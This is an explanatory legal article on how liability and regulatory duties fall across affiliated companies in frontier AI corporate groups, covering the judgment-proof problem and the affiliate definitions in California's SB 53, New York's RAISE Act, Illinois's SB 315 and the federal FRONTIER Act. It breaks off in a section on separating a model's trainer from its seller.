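# Joint liability of affiliated companies in frontier AI groups

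## Corporate groups, limited liability and the companies that build frontier AI

Joint liability of affiliated companies is the responsibility that companies in one corporate group bear for one another's obligations. Ordinary company law imposes very little of it, since each company is responsible for its own debts and its owners risk only what they invested. This matters for AI because corporate groups build most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) and can divide the work among several companies. One may train a model, another sell access to it and a third hold the money. If the model then contributes to a disaster, victims may recover everything or almost nothing, depending on which company has to pay. The prospect of paying also affects how much care the companies take beforehand.

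### Companies, owners and groups

A company is a legal person, separate from the people who own and run it. It can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. So when a company injures someone, the victim's claim is normally against the company alone, and only the company's assets are available to meet it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a new kind of corporation for AI agents to run, modelled on an ordinary company's powers.

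Limited liability means that shareholders can lose only what they invested. If an investor buys $10,000 of shares in a company that later owes $1 million and has nothing left, the investor loses the $10,000 and the creditors go unpaid. The usual defense of the rule is that few people would put savings into a business they do not run if they could lose their homes over one accident there. But the rule gives the same protection to a company that owns shares in another company.

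A corporate group is a set of separate legal companies under common control. A parent is a company that controls another, called its subsidiary. Two people or companies are affiliates if one controls the other or if both have the same controller, so two subsidiaries of one parent are affiliates even if neither owns shares in the other. Control means the power to direct another company's decisions. Depending on the law, the test for control may be holding more than half of the votes or having practical power over management, whatever its source. The rocket company SpaceX and the AI developer xAI were affiliates before either owned the other because Elon Musk controlled both, so SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats their merger as a transaction between entities under common control.

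Under joint and several liability, each of several defendants may have to pay the whole sum. Suppose two companies cause $10 million of harm, and a court puts 80% of the fault on a company that is bankrupt and 20% on one that is solvent. The victim can collect the full $10 million from the solvent company, which may then try to recover $8 million from the bankrupt one. If each company owed only its own share, the victim would get $2 million.

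Two other doctrines, veil piercing and direct liability, let a victim recover from a company's owner. In veil piercing, a court disregards the company and makes the owner pay its debt because he abused its separate status. Suppose the sole shareholder of a company that runs a pizzeria pays his mortgage from its account, keeps no books, and empties the account when a customer with food poisoning sues. A court may make him pay the customer himself. Under direct liability, the owner is liable for his own conduct, even if he ran the company properly. If he knocks down a cyclist while making a delivery, the cyclist can sue him for his driving. Direct liability also applies between companies. A parent whose engineers order staff at a subsidiary's plant to switch off an alarm may be liable for that order. The US Supreme Court distinguished this ground from veil piercing in the pollution case *United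 States v. Bestfoods* (1998).

Courts pierce the corporate veil only in exceptional cases. In 1926 New York's highest court, in an opinion by Benjamin Cardozo, refused to hold the Third Avenue Railway Company liable for a passenger's injuries on a subsidiary's tram line, although the parent owned nearly all of the subsidiary's stock and the two boards had nearly the same members. In 1989, in litigation over the asbestos group Cape Industries, the English Court of Appeal ruled that a group may arrange its companies so that liability for future activities falls on one member rather than another, and that doing so is not in itself a reason to pierce the veil. English courts later allowed injured workers to sue a parent directly for its own negligence.

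### Coverage, duty and payment

Any law that deals with AI groups has to settle which companies it regulates (coverage), which company must do safety work such as testing a model or reporting an incident (duty), and whose money is available for fines or damages (payment). It can settle each of these differently.

In a hypothetical group, Devco trains a model, Saleco sells access to it, and Holdco owns both and keeps the cash. A statute that applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million would not cover Devco if Devco has no customers of its own. It would cover Devco if it counted affiliates' revenue and the total exceeded the threshold. But the duty to test the model may still rest on Devco alone, and a fine for failing to test it may be recoverable only from Devco's own assets. In that case, Holdco's money would not be at risk, even though its revenue helped bring Devco under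 the law.

### The judgment-proof problem

Whether a company can pay for the harm it causes matters not only to its victims, because what a company could lose affects how much care it takes. The economist Steven Shavell explained why in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He calls a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full amount of its liability, even if it has some assets. In his simplest illustration, an injurer with $30,000 may cause $100,000 of harm. A $100,000 judgment would affect this injurer no more than a $30,000 judgment, since either would take everything.

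In the model behind this, *x* is the cost of care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* is the loss if the accident happens. The efficient level of care minimizes *x + p(x)L*, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. At that level, one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Now suppose the injurer has assets *y*, smaller than *L*, and is strictly liable, meaning it owes damages whether or not it was careless. If it is indifferent to risk, it minimizes *x + p(x)y* instead. The smaller *y* is, the less care it takes, and with few enough assets it takes none.

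To illustrate the size of the effect at the scale of frontier AI, suppose a precaution costs $30 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. The columns below compare its value to society with its value to two companies that are strictly liable for the accident.

| | Society | Company with $1 billion | Company with $8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $10 billion | $1 billion | $8 billion |
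| Expected loss without the precaution | $100 million | $10 million | $80 million |
| Expected loss with the precaution | $50 million | $5 million | $40 million |
| Saving | $50 million | $5 million | $40 million |
| Worth $30 million? | Yes | No | Yes |

The precaution prevents $50 million of expected harm for $30 million. A subsidiary with $1 billion in assets saves only $5 million by it, and so does not buy it. The break-even point is $6 billion. Above that figure a company buys the precaution even though it could not pay for the whole accident, so a developer does not have to be fully solvent against the worst case to have a sufficient incentive in this particular choice. (Shavell treats care as effort, because money spent on safety is no longer there to lose. Counting that here would change the subsidiary's saving by $150,000.)

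Under a negligence rule, a company owes damages only if it took less than due care, so taking due care removes the liability entirely instead of making it less likely. If a court would regard the $30 million precaution as due care, the break-even point falls from $6 billion to $3 billion. A company with $4 billion, which would refuse the precaution under strict liability, now buys it to avoid an expected payment of $40 million. The subsidiary still declines, because its whole expected payment is only $10 million. Shavell proves more generally that the problem is less pronounced under negligence than under strict liability, though it persists for companies with small enough assets.

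Limited assets also distort the decision to start a project. With the precaution, the project in the example costs society $80 million: $30 million for safety and $50 million in expected harm. The subsidiary with $1 billion in assets skips the precaution and expects to pay $10 million. It therefore goes ahead with a project worth $40 million to it, though society would be better off without the project. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

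Insurance does not automatically solve this problem, because the companies that need it most have the least reason to buy it. If the subsidiary bought cover for the full $10 billion, nine-tenths of the payout would cover losses it would never have borne itself. In Shavell's model, a company that is indifferent to risk buys no cover. Legislators can require insurance or a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules may keep some parties with low assets out of activities they ought to engage in. Compulsory insurance also weakens the incentive to reduce risk when the insurer cannot observe how careful its customer is. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the same problem on a smaller scale among companies that sell AI legal services, many of which are young and short of funds.

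### Where six groups develop their models

The extent of the problem in frontier AI depends partly on where the developer sits in a corporate group. Alphabet, the parent of Google, books the development costs of its general AI models as "Alphabet-level activities", outside its business segments, according to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*. OpenAI develops its models in a for-profit company that a nonprofit foundation has controlled since a reorganization in October 2025. SpaceX acquired X.AI Holdings Corp. effective February 2, 2026, and includes it in its consolidated accounts. The acquired company's AI business took the name SpaceXAI in July, as reported by Moon (2026) in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*. Meta Platforms gathered its model development in an internal division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in 2025. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company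 with a stated public purpose), develops its Claude models itself and has no parent company. DeepSeek is a separate Chinese company that Liang Wenfeng founded in 2023 with the backing of his hedge fund, High-Flyer.

These descriptions mix legal companies with divisions and accounting categories. A court cannot enter judgment against a division, because a division has no legal existence of its own. If Meta Platforms itself employs the researchers and trains the model, Meta Platforms is the developer, and all its assets are exposed to liability. An accounting category is even less useful for identifying the defendant. Alphabet's annual report for 2025 describes its frontier-model research as centralized work that serves the group's businesses, which shows how Alphabet reports the cost but not which legal company would be the defendant.

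Evidence about who makes the decisions is more useful for direct liability. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes a review forum at Google DeepMind, the group's AI laboratory, that approves the release of models, and a separate council on artificial general intelligence that includes senior managers of Google and members of Alphabet's board. Senior people in the group therefore help oversee the technology, but this does not prove that Alphabet directed a particular release, which is the sort of fact a claim against the parent for its own conduct would need.

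### Thinly funded developers in rich groups

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered whether frontier developers could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. He judged it very implausible that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would be unable to pay, since each had net assets and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He found it plausible that many start-ups would go bankrupt. Their assets were mostly software, know-how and staff, which are hard to sell to pay a judgment, and the staff can leave. OpenAI and Anthropic might raise the money from investors, or the liability might scare investors away.

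Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, used the figures available in mid-2025. He estimated Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $2 billion and said it was growing aggressively. He expected the start-ups to become either very judgment-proof or not judgment-proof at all, so his classification of particular companies may soon be out of date. He also concluded that the race for market share and other pressures distort safety decisions more than the inability to pay damages does.

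He considered xAI less judgment-proof than other start-ups, partly because it controlled a large supercomputer and partly because Elon Musk, the world's richest man, backed it. Creditors could reach the supercomputer, so far as xAI owned it, but they could not reach Musk's fortune unless he chose to pay or a court found a ground for making him. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars in debt and scant revenue joining a far more successful one. The merger gave xAI a parent that could afford to rescue it, but ownership alone likewise gave xAI's creditors no claim on that parent.

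A developer with $100 billion of its own takes the $30 million precaution from the earlier example because it stands to lose the full $10 billion, and it can compensate the victims if the accident happens anyway. An independent start-up with $1 billion refuses the precaution and cannot pay the full compensation, but the people who control it may not have the missing money either. If that start-up instead belongs to a parent with another $100 billion, the group can easily afford both the precaution and the compensation. Yet the victims still collect only $1 billion, and the subsidiary still refuses the precaution if it considers only its own assets. The parent receives the profits if the model succeeds and decides how much capital the subsidiary holds, so the shortfall may be deliberate, unlike the independent start-up's.

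If parent and subsidiary were jointly and severally liable, the group would stand to lose the whole $10 billion. The precaution would then save the group $50 million in expected payments, so the group would pay for it. For this reason, Shavell lists veil piercing and other extensions of liability among the remedies, provided that the additional defendant has assets at stake and can control the party that causes the harm. A rich parent company can meet both conditions.

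The example overstates the danger where the subsidiary is a valuable business. If a developer has $1 billion in the bank but a market value of $300 billion, its parent has $300 billion to lose. A parent may also pay victims voluntarily to protect its name and keep its customers. The parent's incentive to prevent accidents is weakest where the developer earns little and supplies its models to affiliates at low prices, because the value then builds up in companies whose assets victims cannot claim. Shavell's condition of control also limits which owners the remedy should cover. A parent that appoints the developer's managers and sets its safety budget can make an accident less likely, but a pension fund with 2% of the shares cannot.

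## California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The act requires frontier developers to publish information about their models and report serious incidents, and it requires the larger ones to explain how they manage catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as the release of a biological weapon. New York has since adopted much of the act's vocabulary, as has a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act. All three measures count affiliates' revenue in setting how strictly a developer is regulated,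 but they place nearly all duties on the developer itself.

### The definitions in SB 53

According to the text published by the legal database Counsel Stack, the act defines an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person", whether the control is direct or through intermediaries. The definition covers individuals as well as companies.

A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A frontier developer is a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model, so the act can cover a company before its model is finished.

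A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates appear only in this test, not in the definition of a frontier developer, so having a rich parent does not make a company that trains small models a frontier developer.

Revenue from any business counts, so if a supermarket chain owns a developer, the chain's grocery sales go into the total. The definitions do not specify how to treat sales between affiliates, and the treatment could decide a close case. Suppose Devco licenses its model to its sister company Saleco for $300 million, and Saleco sells access to the public for $350 million. Adding the two companies' gross revenues gives $650 million, which is over the threshold. Consolidated accounts would leave out the internal sale and show $350 million, which is under it. The act counts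 the companies' revenue "collectively", which could support either method.

### Control

Whether one company is another's affiliate depends on control, which the act does not define. The missing definition matters little for a wholly owned subsidiary, but it could determine whether a powerful minority investor is a developer's affiliate. Suppose a cloud company owns 35% of a developer, appoints two of its five directors and supplies all its computing power. The two companies are not affiliates if control means a majority of the votes, but they may be if it means practical power over management.

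Other statutes define control. Under California's consumer privacy law, it means holding more than half of the votes, having power over the election of most directors, or having a controlling influence over management. Federal securities rules define it as the power to direct a company's management and policies, whether through votes, a contract or some other means. SB 53's definition of affiliate closely follows the one in those securities rules, so a California court might well borrow their definition of control too. That definition would cover more investors than a majority test.

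The gap affects few companies today, since a developer with more than $500 million of its own revenue counts as large regardless of who controls it. It matters more for young developers with rich backers. If Musk already controlled both SpaceX and xAI, as is assumed in SpaceX's accounts, SpaceX's revenue counted towards xAI's total from the day SB 53 took effect, a month before the merger.

### Duties and fines

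The table below shows how the duties increase with size. It follows *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on September 11, 2025, shortly before the bill passed.

| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| New frontier model | Publish a short report on its uses, languages and restrictions | Also publish summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them |
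| General safety policy | No requirement | Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year |
| Critical safety incident | Report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Same |
| Internal use of models | No requirement | Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of risk assessments, normally every three months |
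| Employees | Do not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers | Also provide an anonymous internal channel |

The penalty also depends on size. According to the committee, a large frontier developer is liable to a fine of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Affiliates' revenue can therefore make a developer subject to the heavier duties and the fine, but the affiliates do not have to write the framework, pay for the safety work or contribute to the fine.

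This can make a developer liable for decisions it did not make. Its framework must describe how it reviews risk assessments before deciding to release a model. If the parent's executives overrule that review to meet a launch date, the developer has violated its framework and owes the fine. A careful developer would write the parent's role into the framework, but SB 53 would still not require the parent to follow it.

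The fine is too small for limited liability to matter much, because almost any company that can afford to train a frontier model can pay $1 million. The maximum was $10 million until the amendments of September 2025, but even that would have been only a third of the $30 million that the precaution cost in the earlier example. The judgment-proof problem concerns compensation for the victims of a disaster, which SB 53 leaves to ordinary law.

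### A small developer with a rich owner

Suppose Smallco trained a frontier model and had revenue of $40 million in 2026. It is a frontier developer but far from a large one. In March 2027, a retailer with $30 billion in revenue buys all its shares. The two companies are now affiliates with combined 2026 revenue of $30.04 billion, so Smallco has become a large frontier developer even though its own sales and model have not changed.

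Smallco must now publish a framework, follow it and send the state its assessments of internal use. California can seek up to $1 million from Smallco for each violation. The retailer has trained no frontier model, so it owes no duties under the act, even though its revenue is the only reason Smallco has them.

The definitions do not settle when the change takes effect. On the more natural reading, the state looks at who Smallco's affiliates are now and adds up what they earned last year, so Smallco becomes large on the day of the purchase. Smallco might argue that it and the retailer did not earn anything "together" in 2026 because they were not yet affiliated, in which case it would become large only in January 2028. If the retailer later sells Smallco to investors who control no other business, Smallco could become small again even though its model and the risks are unchanged, and the same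 doubt about timing would arise.

### Why lawmakers counted affiliates

SB 53 at first had no revenue threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a $100 million threshold in July 2025 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". Lawmakers raised it to $500 million in September, when they narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. The committee's staff then explained that the two tiers put the stricter duties on "better-resourced" developers and kept basic requirements for everyone else.

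The September analysis gives no reason for adding affiliates' revenue. When it discusses who must comply, it leaves affiliates out and describes a large frontier developer as one "whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million". The most likely explanation is that the committee wanted to spare start-ups, but not subsidiaries whose rich parents can pay for compliance. But the act does not make the parent pay. If the retailer gives Smallco no extra money, Smallco must meet a large company's duties from its own small budget.

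The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations objected to the revenue test itself. They argued that the law should apply according to a model's risk, since small companies can also build dangerous models. They quoted the expert group that Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047, which had warned that tests based on a developer's size could miss important companies, such as DeepSeek, and cover huge firms in other industries that were only exploring AI.

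Counting affiliates' revenue partly meets the first worry. If Liang Wenfeng controls both DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer, High-Flyer's revenue counts towards DeepSeek's total, although this matters only if DeepSeek trains a model above the computing threshold. Counting affiliates makes no difference for an independent developer with little revenue. A laboratory could spend $5 billion of investors' money on training and still fall below California's revenue threshold, as long as it sold almost nothing and none of the investors controlled it. The second worry has less force against SB 53, because a huge firm's revenue matters only if the firm trains a frontier model or controls a company that does.

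The September analysis includes only one argument about affiliation, which came from the same business groups. They asked lawmakers to say that a developer's duties do not extend to models that "unaffiliated parties" have substantially modified. They did not ask for the same exclusion for models modified by affiliates, which suggests that even these critics found it reasonable for a developer to answer for changes made elsewhere in its group.

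From January 2027 the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It could propose a definition of control as part of that advice.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally much harsher than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, which it did in March 2026. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses California's $500 million test, with affiliates included, and limits fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report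 incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

New York also goes further than California by requiring large frontier developers to file an ownership statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. This should make the revenue test easier to enforce, because a regulator cannot add up the revenue of affiliates it does not know about. The statement also helps plaintiffs and prosecutors begin to investigate who was in charge. Being named in it does not make an owner liable for the developer's fines.

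Illinois's SB 315 made it the first state to require annual independent audits of compliance with frontier AI safeguards, beginning in 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI both took part in negotiating the law. An audit could show that a developer ignored its own safety policy, and it might help establish whether the developer or its parent made that decision.

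### Revenue and spending in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsor a federal counterpart, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. The sponsors' text of July 22 adopts California's computing threshold but measures size differently. It counts both revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, for the developer and its affiliates together. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. AI spending includes money for developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, however the company accounts for it.

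The spending test responds to the expert group's complaint about huge firms in other industries. Suppose Smallco has had $90 million in revenue and spent $400 million on AI over the past three years. The table compares three owners, assuming each owner's figures count. The retailer and the cloud company each have $30 billion in annual revenue, but the retailer has spent $200 million on AI and the cloud company $12 billion.

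| Smallco's owner | AI spending counted | Smallco in California | Smallco under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors without control | $400 million | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |
| Retailer | $600 million | Large | Frontier developer |
| Cloud company | $12.4 billion | Large | Very large |

Smallco's own model is the same in every row. California treats the retailer and the cloud company alike, while the federal bill distinguishes an owner that is already deeply involved in AI from one that is not. The revenue half of the federal test still leaves a gap, because the laboratory that spends $5 billion on training and sells almost nothing is not large under this bill either.

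Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year. Very large developers would hire an organization licensed by the Department of Commerce to assess whether their safeguards are adequate and report at least every six months.

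These duties also fall on the developer, which could hinder inspections within a corporate group. A very large developer must give its assessor access to the staff, records and systems it needs. If the relevant safety team works for the parent, the developer may be unable to provide that access, and no rule addressed to the parent requires it to help. The audit clause forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, but it does not make clear whether shares in the developer's parent count.

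Large developers would also have to name their owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must list everyone who owns at least 5% of the developer or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%. This may leave out a founder who holds a minority of a listed company's shares but a majority of its votes, depending on how a regulator reads the word "interest". Because the list covers only owners, it would not reveal a sister company, even if that company's revenue and AI spending are why the developer counts as large.

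Rep. Obernolte's office explained when he introduced the bill that its requirements vary with a developer's size. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte said that the bill focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models, and his cosponsor Scott Franklin said that not every developer should face the same rules, but neither explained why affiliates should count toward a developer's size.

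### A missing word in the federal definition

The FRONTIER Act's definition of affiliate has a more basic problem because, read literally, it leaves out direct control. California's definition covers control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The FRONTIER Act's covers an entity that "controls another entity through an intermediary", is controlled by the other entity through an intermediary, or is under common control with it through an intermediary.

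Suppose Holdco owns Midco, and Midco owns Devco. Holdco is Devco's affiliate because it controls Devco through Midco, but Midco is not an affiliate because it controls Devco directly. If Holdco closed Midco and held the Devco shares itself, it would stop being an affiliate too. The simplest corporate group, a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary, would then contain no affiliates. In the table above, a cloud company that owned Smallco directly would add nothing to the total, and Smallco would be neither large nor very large.

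This is almost certainly a mistake. Nobody has offered a reason to treat indirect control as more important than direct control, and the bill has other signs of hasty editing, such as numbering its definitions from 1 to 22 but later referring to them by letter. Courts sometimes correct obvious drafting errors, but they are more reluctant when doing so would expose someone to a penalty. A developer facing fines of $1 million a day would have good reason to insist on the literal wording. The bill lets the Department of Commerce raise the financial thresholds by regulation, but it does not expressly let the department correct the definition.

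The bill also does not define control, and its definition of an affiliate uses "entity" where California's uses "person". Since the bill refers elsewhere to "persons or entities", a court would probably conclude that an individual cannot be an affiliate. That would make little difference to the revenue test, because individuals seldom earn enough to matter, but it could affect whom an emergency order binds.

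### Federal fines and emergency orders

A frontier developer that broke the bill's transparency rules would owe up to $1 million per violation, with each day of a continuing violation counted as a separate violation. A very large developer that broke the rules on outside assessment would face the same maximum. A large developer that failed to file its ownership statement would owe $10,000 a day.

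At this level, limited liability starts to matter. If Devco has $20 million and owes $60 million, the government can collect only a third of the fine. Neither set of penalties lets it collect the rest from Holdco. Devco would also have no financial reason to end the violation on day 40 rather than day 60, because the fines for the first 20 days would already have used up all its money.

The bill does reach affiliates in an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and be renewable. The order would bind the developer, each of its affiliates, the successors of both, and anyone else who knows about it and acts in concert with them, so Holdco could not lawfully take over the model and keep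 running it. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, the order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs.

Anyone bound by an order who violates it would owe up to $10 million per violation, again counted by the day. If Devco kept a suspended model running for five days while an affiliate kept selling access to it, each could owe up to $50 million. The affiliate would owe its fine for its own sales, and the government could not make it pay Devco's as well. The bill thus gives affiliates a duty to obey without making them jointly liable with the developer. The criminal penalties also punish people for their own conduct. A person who willfully directs a violation could face up to ten years in prison, so an executive at the parent who orders Devco to ignore the suspension would be punished for giving that order.

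The missing word in the definition matters less here. A direct parent might not be bound as an affiliate, but it would be bound once it knew of the order and acted in concert with the developer. The government would have to prove both facts, which it does not have to do for an affiliate. An order takes effect when the government serves it on the developer, and the bill does not require separate notice to affiliates, so an affiliate could in principle break an order before hearing about it.

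Affiliates also have a weak position in the appeal procedure. The *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office describes an expedited hearing at which the Secretary must justify the order. The bill gives the developer the right to request that hearing and does not mention affiliates. An affiliate whose business depends on the model could be under the same order and have to rely on the developer to contest it.

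### Which rules would survive

The House referred the bill to two committees on July 23, 2026 (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On November 19, Trahan published an outline of a revised version, which would expand outside assessment and let federal officials order developers to fix inadequate safeguards. The full text of the revision had not appeared by November 29, so it was not yet clear whether the definition of "affiliate" would change.

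The revision would also change the bill's effect on state law. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the November outline would preserve state laws that protect the public more strongly.

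Under the retailer's ownership, Smallco counts as large under California's law but not under the federal bill, because the two have different rules for counting affiliates. If the July text replaced California's rules, Smallco would have only the basic duties of a frontier developer and might not have to publish a safety framework at all. If stronger state laws survived, it would presumably remain subject to California's heavier duties.

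The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) and may prefer to write stronger rules of their own. One Democrat, Representative Pramila Jayapal, has proposed requiring AI companies to obtain renewable federal charters. A chartered company could own computing infrastructure or the AI systems that run on it, but not both. That rule would depend heavily on a sound definition of affiliate, since otherwise a parent company could put its data centers in one subsidiary and its models in another.

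## How a group could divide development to stay outside these laws

The frontier AI statutes regulate companies that train, deploy or operate a model. A group that divides this work among several companies may therefore leave each one narrowly outside the statutory definitions. This section examines six ways a hypothetical group might try to avoid the laws. The conclusions are interpretations of the statutory text, not court rulings.

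Holdco is a listed company with $40 billion in annual revenue. It owns 73% of Devco, a laboratory that trains models, and all of Saleco, which finishes the models and sells access to them. Cloudco, an outside investor, owns the other 27% of Devco and does not control its board. Because Holdco controls both Devco and Saleco, its revenue makes either company a large frontier developer in California and New York if that company meets the basic definition of a frontier developer. Dividing development therefore helps the group only if it keeps its companies out of that definition or avoids the events that trigger particular duties.

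*More on SB 53*, a newsletter essay published in 2025 before the bill passed, argued that a company with more than $500 million in revenue could stay out of the large tier by licensing another developer's base model and customizing it. It predicted that this would become the usual practice for commercial reasons, and that California would then try to regulate the customizers too. The essay was about unaffiliated companies, but the same division is easier inside a group, where one owner can decide which company trains the model and which customizes it.

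### Splitting the training

Suppose Devco trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and passes it to Saleco, which adds 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). The total is

8 × 10^25 + 5 × 10^25 = 1.3 × 10^26.

The finished model is a frontier model because SB 53 counts the computing power used for later reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. But under the definitions published by Counsel Stack, a frontier developer is a person who trained the model, or initiated its training, and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. Devco has used 80% of that amount and Saleco 50%. Read literally, the act imposes no duties on either company, even though it covers their model. Their affiliation does not change this, since the act combines affiliates only when counting revenue.

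California's best response is probably to argue that Holdco is the developer. If Holdco approved the whole project, rented the computers and assigned one stage to each subsidiary, it arguably initiated the training and intended to use all 1.3 × 10^26 operations. If so, Holdco would have to write the safety framework and pay any fines itself. It would have been better off letting Devco do all the training on its own initiative, because Holdco would then have been an affiliate with no duties.

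Under agency law, a court could also treat Saleco's 5 × 10^25 operations as Devco's own if Devco chose the data and targets for Saleco's stage and Saleco merely carried out its instructions. One company is another's agent if both agree that it will act on the other's behalf and under its control. Ownership alone does not establish agency. Devco's early plans also matter, because a laboratory that began the run intending to finish it, and moved the last stage to Saleco only after talking to lawyers, had initiated the training with the necessary intention.

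A reader who commented on *More on SB 53* suggested a broader reading, in which a company that fine-tunes a model must also count the original training run, because the rule for measuring the model includes it. Saleco would then be responsible for the full 1.3 × 10^26. The words "the person has used" weigh against this reading. It would also turn a start-up that downloaded a frontier model and spent a few thousand dollars adjusting it into a frontier developer, and a court would probably hesitate to go that far.

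The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a better solution. It copies California's definition of a frontier developer, but defines "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Devco and Saleco planned the two stages together, so they are one person that used 1.3 × 10^26 operations. An unrelated start-up that modifies a published model is not acting in concert with anyone and remains outside the act. The act does not specify which member of such a group must publish the reports or pay the fine. If the attorney general could collect the whole fine from any member, the definition would create a form of joint liability.

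California's earlier bill, the vetoed SB 1047, also included groups acting in concert in its definition of "person", according to Morgan Lewis' *California’s SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024). SB 53's own definitions do not define "person", and a developer would argue that the legislature left the phrase out on purpose.

The federal FRONTIER Act and the Senate-passed version of Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, both omit the words "the person has used". They refer to training a frontier model "using" enough computing power, which could mean the power used for all of the model's training or only the developer's share. Rep. Trahan's office supports the wider meaning in its section-by-section summary, which describes a frontier developer as any entity that trained such a model or initiated its training. The table shows how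 the wording affects Devco and Saleco.

| Law or bill | Whose computing power counts | Group acting in concert is one person | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The developer's own | Not in the act's definitions | A gap, unless Holdco initiated the training or one company acted for another |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The developer's own | Yes | Devco and Saleco are a frontier developer together |
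| SB 315 (Illinois Senate version) | Probably everything used to train the model | Yes | Saleco is covered, and probably the two together |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Probably everything used to train the model | No | Saleco is covered, and perhaps Devco for starting the training |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed on May 19, would have provided that the original trainer was not the developer of a version that an "unaffiliated person" created. By implication, Devco might have remained the developer of a version that its affiliate Saleco created. Two days later she filed another *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) that deleted the passage without giving a reason, which left open whether the original trainer is the developer of an affiliate's version.

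Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's briefing, advises companies that modify frontier models, as Saleco does, to check whether New York's act covers them.

Splitting the training also works only for models close to the threshold. Two companies that each stay within 10^26 operations can train a model with at most 2 × 10^26, and a model that needs 10^27 would require ten companies. Only a handful of models now exceed the threshold, but Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As the largest training runs grow, splitting will become less useful to the leading developers and will mainly suit companies some way behind them.

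### Separating the trainer from the seller

Now suppose Devco does all the training, so it is certainly a frontier developer, and Saleco only sells access. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. Deploying a model means making it available to a "third party", unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

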